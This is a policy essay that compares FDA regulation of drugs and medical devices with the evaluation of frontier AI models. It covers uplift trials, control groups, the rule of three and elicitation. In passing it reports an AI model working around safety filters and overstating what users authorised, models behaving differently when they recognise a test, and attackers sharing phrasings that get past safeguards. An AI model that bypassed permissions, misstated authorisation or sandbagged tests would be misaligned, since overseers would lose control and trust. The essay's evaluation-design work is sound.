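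So the lack of a stated use is partly a commercial choice. FDA (2017) says the agency reviews medical products before sale for "a specified intended use", and a drug company couldn't avoid the requirement by leaving the use blank. A law could likewise require AI developers to specify uses and provide evidence for each. Few developers would welcome this, since much of a general-purpose model's value comes from uses nobody planned. Regulators could instead approve particular applications, users or protections against particular threats.

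### Approval by application

AI Now's memo favoured FDA-style rules for finished applications. The United States already has such rules for medical AI. A company that sells software for finding tumours on scans generally needs FDA authorisation to market it as a medical device for that purpose.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, August 2026) is a census of every AI device the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which collect new data according to a plan. Even that number may be too high, because the paper's own breakdown classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective. Only three devices had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the other trials measured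 diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate.

The main reason is that device law asks for less than drug law. Companies can bring an AI device to market by three routes:

- **510(k) clearance.** The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It may not need a new clinical trial, and the older device may have arrived by the same route.
- **De Novo classification.** A company with a novel device has to show independently that it is safe and effective.
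- **Premarket approval.** The company must provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. This route is for high-risk devices and comes closest to drug approval.

Nearly all AI medical devices authorised by the FDA take the easiest route, 510(k), which relies on a device's similarity to one already on the market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices authorised up to 2023, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. The maker of a new drug can't rely on its similarity to an older one and has to show an effect in patients.

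The census probably understates how much testing took place, because Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials and could miss unregistered studies and companies' private data. They had no comparison group of ordinary devices, so they can't tell whether AI devices have weaker evidence. Accuracy is also a sensible measure for a tool that detects broken bones. Still, all these products had a stated purpose, and very few had a public trial showing that patients did better. A regulator that approves AI by application would have to demand evidence about outcomes as well as a stated use.

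A stated use at least lets outsiders recognise failure. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of a hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Nobody could calculate such figures for a product whose only stated purpose is to be helpful.

The FDA may also be loosening its rules for newer tools. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot in which four companies can offer digital health products without standard authorisation in return for performance data.

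Approval by application also leaves a gap, because a patient who wants medical advice can ask a general-purpose model without using an approved application.

### Approval by named users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Mythos as a general-purpose model similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and supported the restriction. Anthropic had released a general-purpose model for one use rather than building a specialised security product.

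Drug regulators have two arrangements that look similar. One is expanded access, or compassionate use, which lets seriously ill patients take an unapproved drug outside a trial. FDA's *Expanded Access* sets out the conditions, and Stanford University's *Expanded Access Programs* notes that the FDA must determine that a request meets them. The company must also be willing to supply the drug.

The FDA can restrict the distribution of approved drugs that are too dangerous for ordinary prescribing. It can limit them to certain facilities or specially trained doctors under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Approval with restrictions to assure safe use*. Such programmes can also require laboratory tests before each prescription or enter patients in a registry, according to the FDA's *What's in a REMS?*

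Thalidomide, the sedative whose effects led to the 1962 law, eventually reached American patients in this way, when the FDA approved it for painful skin sores in people with leprosy. The FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Thalidomide* lists the conditions shown in the table.

| | Expanded access | Thalidomide | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the product | Patients with a serious disease, no satisfactory alternative and no way to join a trial | Patients whose doctor and pharmacy have registered | Organisations that build or maintain critical software |
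| What the FDA has found | It has not found the drug safe and effective | The drug works for one indication and is safe enough under restrictions | Nothing, as the FDA has no role |
| Who controls access | The FDA, the doctor and the company | Doctors and pharmacies, under a programme developed with the FDA | Anthropic |
| Main conditions | The likely benefit justifies the risk, and treatment doesn't interfere with trials | Pregnancy tests, contraception and at most a month's supply | Defensive security work and, for later partners, Anthropic's security requirements |

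Like expanded access, Glasswing gave users the product before general release. But expanded access is a last resort for individual patients, while Anthropic chose organisations whose work protects large numbers of other people. When Anthropic added about 150 partners in June, it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

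The restrictions on thalidomide are a closer match, since they are also meant to keep a useful product away from situations where it would do great harm. The FDA announced that it would re-examine the whole distribution system if even one fetus was exposed to thalidomide. That commitment set a pre-specified endpoint for the period after release. In its June announcement, Anthropic named no event that would trigger a similar review of Glasswing.

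The announcement provides some evidence of benefit, since the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within about two months. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking and patching had become the bottleneck. A trial of Glasswing's stated use would have needed an endpoint that measured protection more directly, such as the number of serious flaws that partners repaired within 90 days.

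Approving a model only for named users also depends on vetting them well. A vetted company can still employ a dishonest engineer or have its password stolen. Anthropic now requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, so that it can monitor for misuse. Vetting also gets harder as access grows. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had given access to roughly 200.

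### Approval by threat

A regulator could also permit every use of a model, provided the model stays below a limit for each of a few serious threats. This suits general-purpose models because nobody has to predict what people will do with them. But the regulator must still predict the threats, and a fixed list can miss some, as OpenAI's list did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

As of November 2026, Anthropic limits its models by both type of threat and type of user. It sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with safeguards that block or weaken its performance in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards that restore those uses.

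This arrangement partly serves the purpose of an indication and its contraindications. A regulator could write a separate endpoint for each product, because a single threshold for the underlying model would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. The endpoint for Fable might limit how often skilled testers get past the safeguards. The endpoint for Mythos, whose users need the dangerous abilities, might test whether Anthropic's checks keep out impostors and whether its monitoring catches misuse.

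### A product that keeps changing

Fable and Mythos also show how hard it is to say what a test result applies to. A drug manufacturer usually needs the FDA's permission even to change the dose, packaging or manufacturing plan. An AI developer can replace a model within weeks. It can also connect the existing model to new tools, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or adjust its safeguards. Any of these changes can affect what users are able to do.

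Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in about seven months. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on the test of rediscovering software flaws, and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. If a regulator had set a limit of 80%, 5.1 would have passed and 5.2 would have failed. An approval that covered "Mythos" by name would still have applied to 5.2, even though it exceeded the limit.

Makers of medical AI have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* found 69 AI devices for detection, diagnosis or triage on the US market in June 2022. Eight were improved versions of earlier products that their makers had submitted to the FDA again. Requiring a full submission for every improvement discourages useful updates, but letting makers update without limit would make the original review almost worthless.

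The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan, which a company can include when it applies to sell an AI device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, including acceptance criteria, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the updated device meets the criteria.

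A hypothetical program looks for bleeding on brain scans. The company that makes it expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner and plans to retrain the program on images from it. The plan might require the new version to detect at least 95% of bleeds in 1,000 scans that the developers have never used, with false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy patients. The company could then release a version that detects 96% with 7% false alarms, but not one that detects 93%, even if it is faster. If the company wants the program to look for tumours as well, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers only bleeding.

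This is pre-specification for products that change, and parts of it would transfer easily to frontier models. A developer could agree in advance on how to test a new filter for dangerous requests, or what a model must do before it gets access to a new tool. Abulibdeh and colleagues also recommend two practices that would be useful outside medicine: strict versioning, so that everyone knows which version a test covered, and triggers that require the developer to retest.

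Retraining a general-purpose model is harder to plan for, because the developer may not know which abilities will improve. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its broader skill at understanding and changing complex software. A plan that permitted "better programming" and tested only programming could therefore have allowed the release of a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws. For a change of that size, the acceptance tests would have to cover every serious threat on the regulator's list, including those the developer did not intend to affect.

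## Control groups in drug trials and comparison in AI evaluations

If 10 of 100 amateurs finish a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, a regulator still needs to know how many would have finished it without the model. The model has changed little if nine would have, but it has given ten people a dangerous ability if none would have. Drug trials answer this kind of question with a control arm, a group of patients who don't receive the drug, to show what would have happened without it.

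### Why drug trials need a control arm

CAST tested drugs against irregular heartbeats, and its investigators could attribute the extra deaths to the drugs only because the trial had a placebo group. Many people die in the year after a heart attack, so a doctor who lost a patient on one of the drugs couldn't tell whether the drug or the heart disease had caused the death.

The control group has to resemble the treated group, so researchers assign patients at random. Suppose doctors instead choose who gets an ineffective drug, and prefer patients who look strong enough to take it. Of the 100 patients on the drug, 80 have mild disease and 20 have severe disease. Of the 100 without it, 40 have mild disease and 60 have severe disease. If 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases die, there are 16 deaths on the drug and 28 without it, so the ineffective drug seems to prevent more than two in five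 deaths.

A statistician could correct for severity if somebody had recorded it, but random assignment also guards against differences that nobody recorded or thought of. The groups may still differ by chance, which the significance test allows for. Researchers conceal each assignment until the patient has joined the trial, so that doctors can't steer a favoured patient towards the drug.

Section 314.126 of the FDA's regulations accepts a placebo, another dose of the drug, no treatment, or an existing treatment as a control. It also accepts historical controls, meaning earlier patients whose outcomes are on record, but reserves them for special circumstances, such as diseases with high and predictable death rates, or drugs with a self-evident effect, like general anaesthetics. If nearly everyone with a certain cancer dies within six months, and half the patients on a new drug are alive after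 three years, doctors have little need for a placebo group to see that the drug works.

In most diseases, past patients make a poor comparison group because ordinary care keeps improving. If researchers compare patients on a new drug with patients from ten years ago, they credit the drug with every other improvement since then. External controls, meaning any comparison group from outside the trial, can also include current patients at other hospitals, but these may differ from the trial's patients in ways nobody measured.

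Researchers have already used controlled trials to measure how a model changes what one person can do. The release of a model has no control arm, however, because the developer opens the model to everybody, so its effect on the world can't be measured in the same way.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

An uplift study compares how people with a model and people without one perform on the same task. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition in which the people without the model use "status quo tools" such as internet search.

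*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the uplift study that most resembles a drug trial. The study, run in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but AI tools were blocked. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

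The primary endpoint was completion of all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues registered it publicly before participants began, and registered the statistical analysis plan later, but before unblinding. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The team lowered the success threshold for one task after the laboratory work ended, but while the data were still blinded.

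Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three tasks. This gives no sign that the models helped, but it is only weak evidence that they didn't. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase (from 6.6% to about 17%). The team had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%. Given the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

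Other measures favoured the group with models, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In that group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant, so a team that chose which participants to count after seeing the data could have reported a success. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

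AI trials have no equivalent of a placebo. Participants know whether they have access to a model, and those without it may become discouraged or break the rules by using one. In one trial, four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

### Trials by AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. Amazon has since run a much larger trial. In that trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks as an exercise. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

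The table sets these trials beside two by Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| | Laboratory trial | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Mythos Preview | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices | Groups of 8 to 10 | PhD-level biologists: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 6 with no model | 527 people with some relevant education |
| Comparator | Internet without AI | Basic internet resources | Internet only, and older models | Internet search |
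| Main outcome | Completing three laboratory tasks | Expert score for a written plan | Critical failures in a written laboratory protocol, out of 18 | Expert ratings of written plans |
| Stated limit | None | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score | Notable if the average is below 1.8 failures | A significant gain of at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans |
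| Result | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without | 63% with the model, 25% without (2.53 times) | 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Over the limit for radiological attacks only |
| Registration | Public, before the start | None mentioned | None mentioned | Criteria set beforehand, but no public registration mentioned |
| Age of the models in December 2026 | About a year and a half | About a year and a half | Eight months, with newer versions since | Unnamed model in a paper from July |

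The results in different columns can't be ranked against one another. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly, because some studies use written tests and others involve physical work in a laboratory. A good written plan is a surrogate endpoint for a successful attack, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that help with the written part may not help people complete the practical work.

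Opus 4's uplift ratio was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. That was sensible, since the ratio depends heavily on a small control group. If those 8 to 10 people had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.86. Anthropic had also stated that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk, but a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's average, so no model could have reached fivefold in this trial.

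In the Mythos Preview trial, the stated limit was an average of 1.8 critical failures among people with the model. Anthropic would have considered a lower average notable, regardless of how the control group performed. People with the model did write significantly better protocols than the six people with only the internet, which showed that the model helped.

The same trial illustrates a problem with historical controls. People with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures in an earlier round, fewer than the 6.6 for people with the newer Opus 4.6. The newer model may not have been worse, because participants in the earlier round could spread their 16 hours of work over four days, while those in the later round had only three.

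Amazon's trial comes closest to a working release gate. After the model exceeded the limit for radiological attacks, the company changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limit when retested. Gupta and colleagues also corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and required a gain both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. These rules make false alarms less likely but make it easier to miss a real danger, particularly with only 35 to 49 people in each group for each type of weapon.

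### Estimates in place of a control group

Some exercises that developers call uplift trials have no control arm. In another Mythos Preview test, ten biologists all used the model, and graders judged how much it had helped them. In an Anthropic exercise with Claude Mythos 5, six two-person teams planned how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours for work that the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic included an internet-only group in a separate chemistry exercise with Mythos 5, and reported significant uplift compared with that group.

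Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a repeat of the crop exercise, in which seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

They may be right, but people are poor at estimating what would have happened otherwise. Before the laboratory trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large gain they expected did not appear. During the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that it did.

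Proper trials are slow and expensive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during that time. A developer typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on each model. This plan only works if a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded.

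### Choosing the comparator

Anthropic compares its models with the internet because its researchers consider the internet "the most easily accessible alternative". Comparing a model with older models shows whether the new release adds anything, and comparing it with rivals shows whether withholding it would make much difference. Human experts provide an absolute standard. But a model that knows more than an expert may still not help a beginner much, because the beginner doesn't know what to ask or when the answer is wrong.

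The choice of comparison can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, assessed early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model beat every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. On a set of practical tasks for AI agents, it did well but didn't surpass other leading models. Someone could therefore cite the same assessment as evidence that the model was superhuman at virology or that it was no more dangerous than its rivals. The assessment didn't compare people working with the model to people working without it, so it couldn't show how much the model helped anyone.

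In Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. A rule that a new model must be no worse than "the previous model" would therefore have to specify which model that is.

The choice of participants matters as well, because a trial on novices can't settle whether a model is safe to give to experts. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a lone amateur mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, and still lacks practical skill. A state programme may gain less in relative terms because it is already capable, but a small improvement could enable it to do more damage.

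### Moving baselines

If each new model only has to be about as safe as the one before, risk can rise a long way without any model failing. Suppose a regulator allows each release to give people up to 1.5 times as much help with a dangerous task as its predecessor. After three releases the help could be 3.4 times the original level, and after five, 7.6 times. Drug regulators know this problem from non-inferiority trials, in which a series of drugs can each be slightly worse than the last.

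Measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, both compared with internet access. With Sonnet 3.7 as the baseline, the uplift from Opus 4 would have been only about 1.65, well below the 2.8 limit, even though the people using Opus 4 would have written the same plans.

Judging a model by its predecessor also carries over any mistake in the earlier judgement. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model's own misbehaviour. By September, Anthropic was describing the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.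 Opus 5 may still be safe, but the comparison with Fable 5 had become less reassuring.

The internet as a baseline also changes over time. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results, or their control group would have been using AI. Anthropic dealt with this problem in its tests of Opus 4 by measuring success relative to what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

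Fixing the baseline at one date stops it from drifting, but it can lead a regulator to blame a new model for dangers that already exist. If five rival products give amateurs the same help, blocking a sixth protects almost nobody. But all six developers could make that argument, and then none would need safeguards. A regulator could avoid this by using the fixed baseline to decide whether models of a given ability need safeguards, and a recent baseline only to estimate what a particular release adds.

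### Harm to people who never used the model

Once everyone can use a model, no untreated group remains for comparison. Suppose reported break-ins to computer networks rise by 20% in the year after a release. The model may have caused the whole increase, or it may have helped defenders and prevented a larger one. Rival developers also released models that year, criminals changed their methods, and companies may have become better at detecting attacks. The year before the release is a weak historical control because cybercrime is far less predictable than the course of an untreated fatal cancer.

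Even if a developer gave access to only a random half of the public, it could miss the harm completely. Suppose two million people apply, one million get the model, and some of them use it to defraud 1,000 applicants, regardless of whether the victims have the model. About 500 victims would be in each group, so comparing the groups would show no harm.

Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because vaccinating people also protects their neighbours, so they sometimes randomise whole villages and compare the number of infections in each. This works if infections mostly spread within a village. Randomising access to an AI model by region would work less well, because an attacker with access can reach victims in other regions.

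Comparing the crimes that people with and without access commit would be better than comparing victims, but the police often don't know who carried out an attack, let alone which software the attacker used. The developer can see misuse on its own servers but not what people without access do.

Harms to users themselves are much easier to study. A developer could randomly give some accounts a new version that discusses medicines more freely, leave others on the old version, and compare how often users report acting on bad advice. It could test a new safeguard the same way. Some people would open a second account to get the other version, which would shrink the measured difference but not remove it.

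### Staggered access

Public health researchers sometimes introduce a vaccine one district at a time, in random order. Every district gets it eventually, and those still waiting serve as the control group. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge trial.

AI developers already stagger access, but not at random. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a Mythos-class model before releasing one to the public. But a researcher can't simply compare those partners with everyone else, because Anthropic picked them for the importance of their software. Such companies probably have better security teams and attract more attacks.

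A lottery would fix this with few drawbacks. Suppose 300 organisations qualify for a restricted security model and the developer can support only 150 of them at first. It could draw 150 names, admit the rest three months later, and in the meantime compare how many serious flaws each group repaired and how many break-ins it suffered. The trial would still somewhat underestimate the benefit, because a repair by one organisation also protects others that use the same code.

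Staggering a public release by country would be less informative about misuse, because people can disguish their location and attackers in the first countries to get the model can choose victims in the last. If the model is useful, people in the later countries also go without its benefits during the delay. A few months might be enough to show a difference in harms that are common and mostly local, such as students cheating in exams. A catastrophe that happens once in ten years almost certainly wouldn't occur during the delay, whether or not the model had made it more likely.

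### The rule of three

Evaluators often have to judge a rare harm from tests in which it never happened. For events that should practically never occur, they can do this without a control group, by working out how high the true rate could be. If a model does something harmful with probability *p* in each test, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

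(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Finding no harmful events in 300 tests excludes rates above about 1%. The last column of the table shows how many more tests an evaluator needs if one harmful event occurs.

| Rate to exclude | Tests with no events | Tests with one event |
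|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Automated tests of a model can reach a sample size of 30,000 fairly easily, but trials with people can't. The laboratory trial cost about $12,000 per participant, so 30,000 participants would cost around $370 million.

Even a rate of 1 harmful event in 10,000 tasks may be too high for a product with many users. At 100 million tasks a day, it would mean 10,000 harmful events daily. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A test with 3,000 tasks would miss behaviour that rare at least 74% of the time.

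The rule also depends on the tests being independent and resembling real use. If 30,000 tests are slight variations on 300 scenarios, finding no failures may rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

Adversaries break both assumptions. A random test samples the requests that people might make, but an attacker searches for one that works and learns from each refusal. Even without learning, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The closest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, where bacteria that survive a drug multiply and spread.

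Attackers also share the phrasings that get past a model's safeguards. Suppose one phrasing in a million works every time. An evaluator who tries 30,000 at random has a 97% chance of missing it, but once an attacker finds it and posts it online, everyone who copies it succeeds on the first attempt. The limit of 1 in 10,000 would still be correct for ordinary users, who never type that phrasing.

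## Testing for dangerous capability instead of benefit

The rule of three assumes that each test could have revealed the harm. If testers use a model clumsily, it may fail 30,000 dangerous tasks that a patient criminal could get it to complete. Clumsy testing tends to hide a drug's effects or a model's abilities. This usually hurts a drug's sponsor, which has to show that the drug has an effect, but it helps an AI developer, which has to show that a dangerous ability is absent.

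### Trials that find no difference

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A sponsor that compares an effective drug with a placebo needs this sensitivity to succeed. If patients forget their pills, or doctors enrol people who don't have the disease, the two groups' results look alike and the sponsor has wasted its money. The sponsor therefore has good reason to run the trial well. A positive result also shows that the trial had assay sensitivity, because it detected a difference.

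The incentive weakens when the sponsor hopes to find no difference. In a non-inferiority trial, the sponsor compares a new drug with an established one and tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a stated margin. Sponsors often use this design when an existing treatment prevents death or lasting harm, because giving patients a placebo would usually be unethical.

Suppose an established drug relieves 60% of patients, a placebo relieves 40%, and the non-inferiority margin is 10 percentage points. A new drug that is no better than the placebo relieves 40% of patients in a well-run trial, 20 points fewer than the established drug, and fails. But if only a quarter of the patients take their pills, the established drug relieves 45%. The gap shrinks to five points, and the new drug would pass as non-inferior about 60% of the time in a trial with 1,000 patients in each group.

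The FDA lists other faults that shrink the gap. The sponsor may enrol patients who would have recovered anyway, or let patients take other medicines. Doctors who know that every patient is on an active drug may record improvement too readily. The FDA warns that in these trials there may be "a much weaker stimulus" to prevent such errors. Sponsors still have some reason to run a careful trial. Imprecise measurements make it harder to rule out a difference as large as the margin, and a sponsor that believes its drug is better than the old one wants a trial that can show it.

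A non-inferiority trial can't show by itself that it could have told an effective drug from an ineffective one, so the FDA relies on evidence from outside the trial. Earlier trials of the same design should have regularly found the established drug better than a placebo, and the new trial should match them in its patients, treatments and quality. The margin can't be larger than the smallest benefit the established drug reliably provides, or a drug with no effect could pass. For some conditions, including depression and anxiety, this evidence is hard to get because effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo in trials. For those conditions, a finding that a new drug is "no worse" than the established one is weak evidence that it works.

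### Weak elicitation

Testers can make the same kind of mistake with an AI model. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that can complete 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks. A skilled team with plenty of time could get one model to complete 70%. The developer's testers give it simple instructions, one attempt at each task and no special tools, and it completes 50%. The model passes, and the developer sells it to people who can spend months getting it to complete 70%.

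Adding tasks wouldn't correct the error. With 1,000 tasks, the usual margin of error around a score of 50% is about three points, so the developer could state with great confidence that the model is below the limit. The error comes from the elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Testers can fine-tune the model on similar tasks, connect it to tools, have several copies divide the work, or improve the instructions. They can also let it try again, since an attacker who can check whether an attack worked needs only one success.

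*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has observed that models often fail without tools or scaffolding (software that helps a model plan, act and retry) but succeed when testers elicit their abilities better. The paper concludes that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test set-up unless it comes with a description of the elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) applies this to regulation, arguing that a developer's result is a lower bound on what the model can do. However, a rule that blocks models above 60% needs an upper bound.

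Judging a model's danger from capability tests requires assumptions. Evaluators often look for precursors, simpler abilities that a model should acquire before it becomes dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this works only if enough time passes between the precursor and the dangerous ability for someone to notice and stop. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can lead even a skilled team to underestimate them.

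Nobody knows how often developers have passed a dangerous model this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests generally could not rule out a given harmful ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk, partly because they usually test one AI tool at a time, while a real project might combine several.

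Developers don't always exploit a weak test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing as a shared aim of companies' policies, and OpenAI took precautions with Astra because it could not rule out a critical ability. But a developer can unintentionally fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year of tests.

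### Positive controls

Drug regulators have a good method for checking whether a test could have detected a harm. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat measured on an electrocardiogram, and this can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm. Sponsors test for this effect in healthy volunteers. An increase of about 5 milliseconds is enough to concern regulators, and a badly run study could easily miss it.

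The sponsor therefore gives some volunteers a positive control, a drug that reliably lengthens the interval. If the study detects the control's effect but none from the new drug, that is evidence that the new drug doesn't lengthen the interval. Under FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), the control must produce a statistically significant increase, and the study must be able to detect an increase of about 5 milliseconds. A control with a huge effect wouldn't show that the study can detect an increase that small. The control should also have roughly its usual effect, because a much smaller one suggests that something went wrong.

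Comparing a drug with a placebo isn't enough to show that the drug is harmless. If equally few people have a side effect in both groups, the drug may be harmless or the investigators may have missed the side effect.

An AI evaluator could easily copy the method. It would give the testing team two unlabeled models, the one awaiting release and an older one from which an expert team has already obtained a score of 65%. If the testers get only 45% from the older model, the evaluator rejects their result for the new one. The older model's score should be close to the 60% limit, because almost any team would detect the ability of a model that can complete 95% of the tasks. As a harder check, the evaluator could train a copy of a capable model to hide an ability and see whether the testers can recover it.

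One control may not be enough. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models testing with a separate detection rate for each level of danger, and an estimate of a system's danger can be trusted only if the rate is high at every level that matters. A team that is good at finding models that help with ordinary hacking might still be poor at finding one that can bring down a power grid. Another weakness is that the new model may respond to techniques that nobody needed, or had invented, for the old one.

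### Minimum effort and outside testers

The FDA lets a sponsor leave out the positive control if the sponsor has heart data at exposures well above the highest that patients are likely to have, commonly twice as high. A drug that doesn't lengthen the QT interval at double the exposure probably won't do so in ordinary use. The equivalent for AI would be to put much more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than a likely attacker could.

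The European Code of Practice already requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The developer still decides what misusers could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% on this point for promising to match the resources of likely attackers. It called for more detail on what the company assumed those resources to be and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

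A protocol could state the testing effort in advance, for example five engineers for four weeks, $200,000 of computing and up to 100 attempts at each task. It could also require the developer to report how the score changed during the test. A model that scored 40% after one week, 46% after two and 50% after four was still improving when the testers stopped, so its true limit could easily be above 60%. Scores of 49%, 50% and 50% would be better grounds for a pass. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, asked for research on how scores change with testing effort in early 2025 because it wanted evaluations to give "reliable upper bounds" on performance within a given budget.

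Outside testers don't profit from the release, and they may try things that the developer's staff didn't think of. The regulator could give them a reason to look hard by paying them for each additional task they get the model to complete. But they may find less than the developer would, because a team that can't fine-tune a model or switch off its refusals may mistake the model's safeguards for a lack of ability. Open Philanthropy reported that outside evaluators already had limited access to models, and it expected tighter security to limit that access further.

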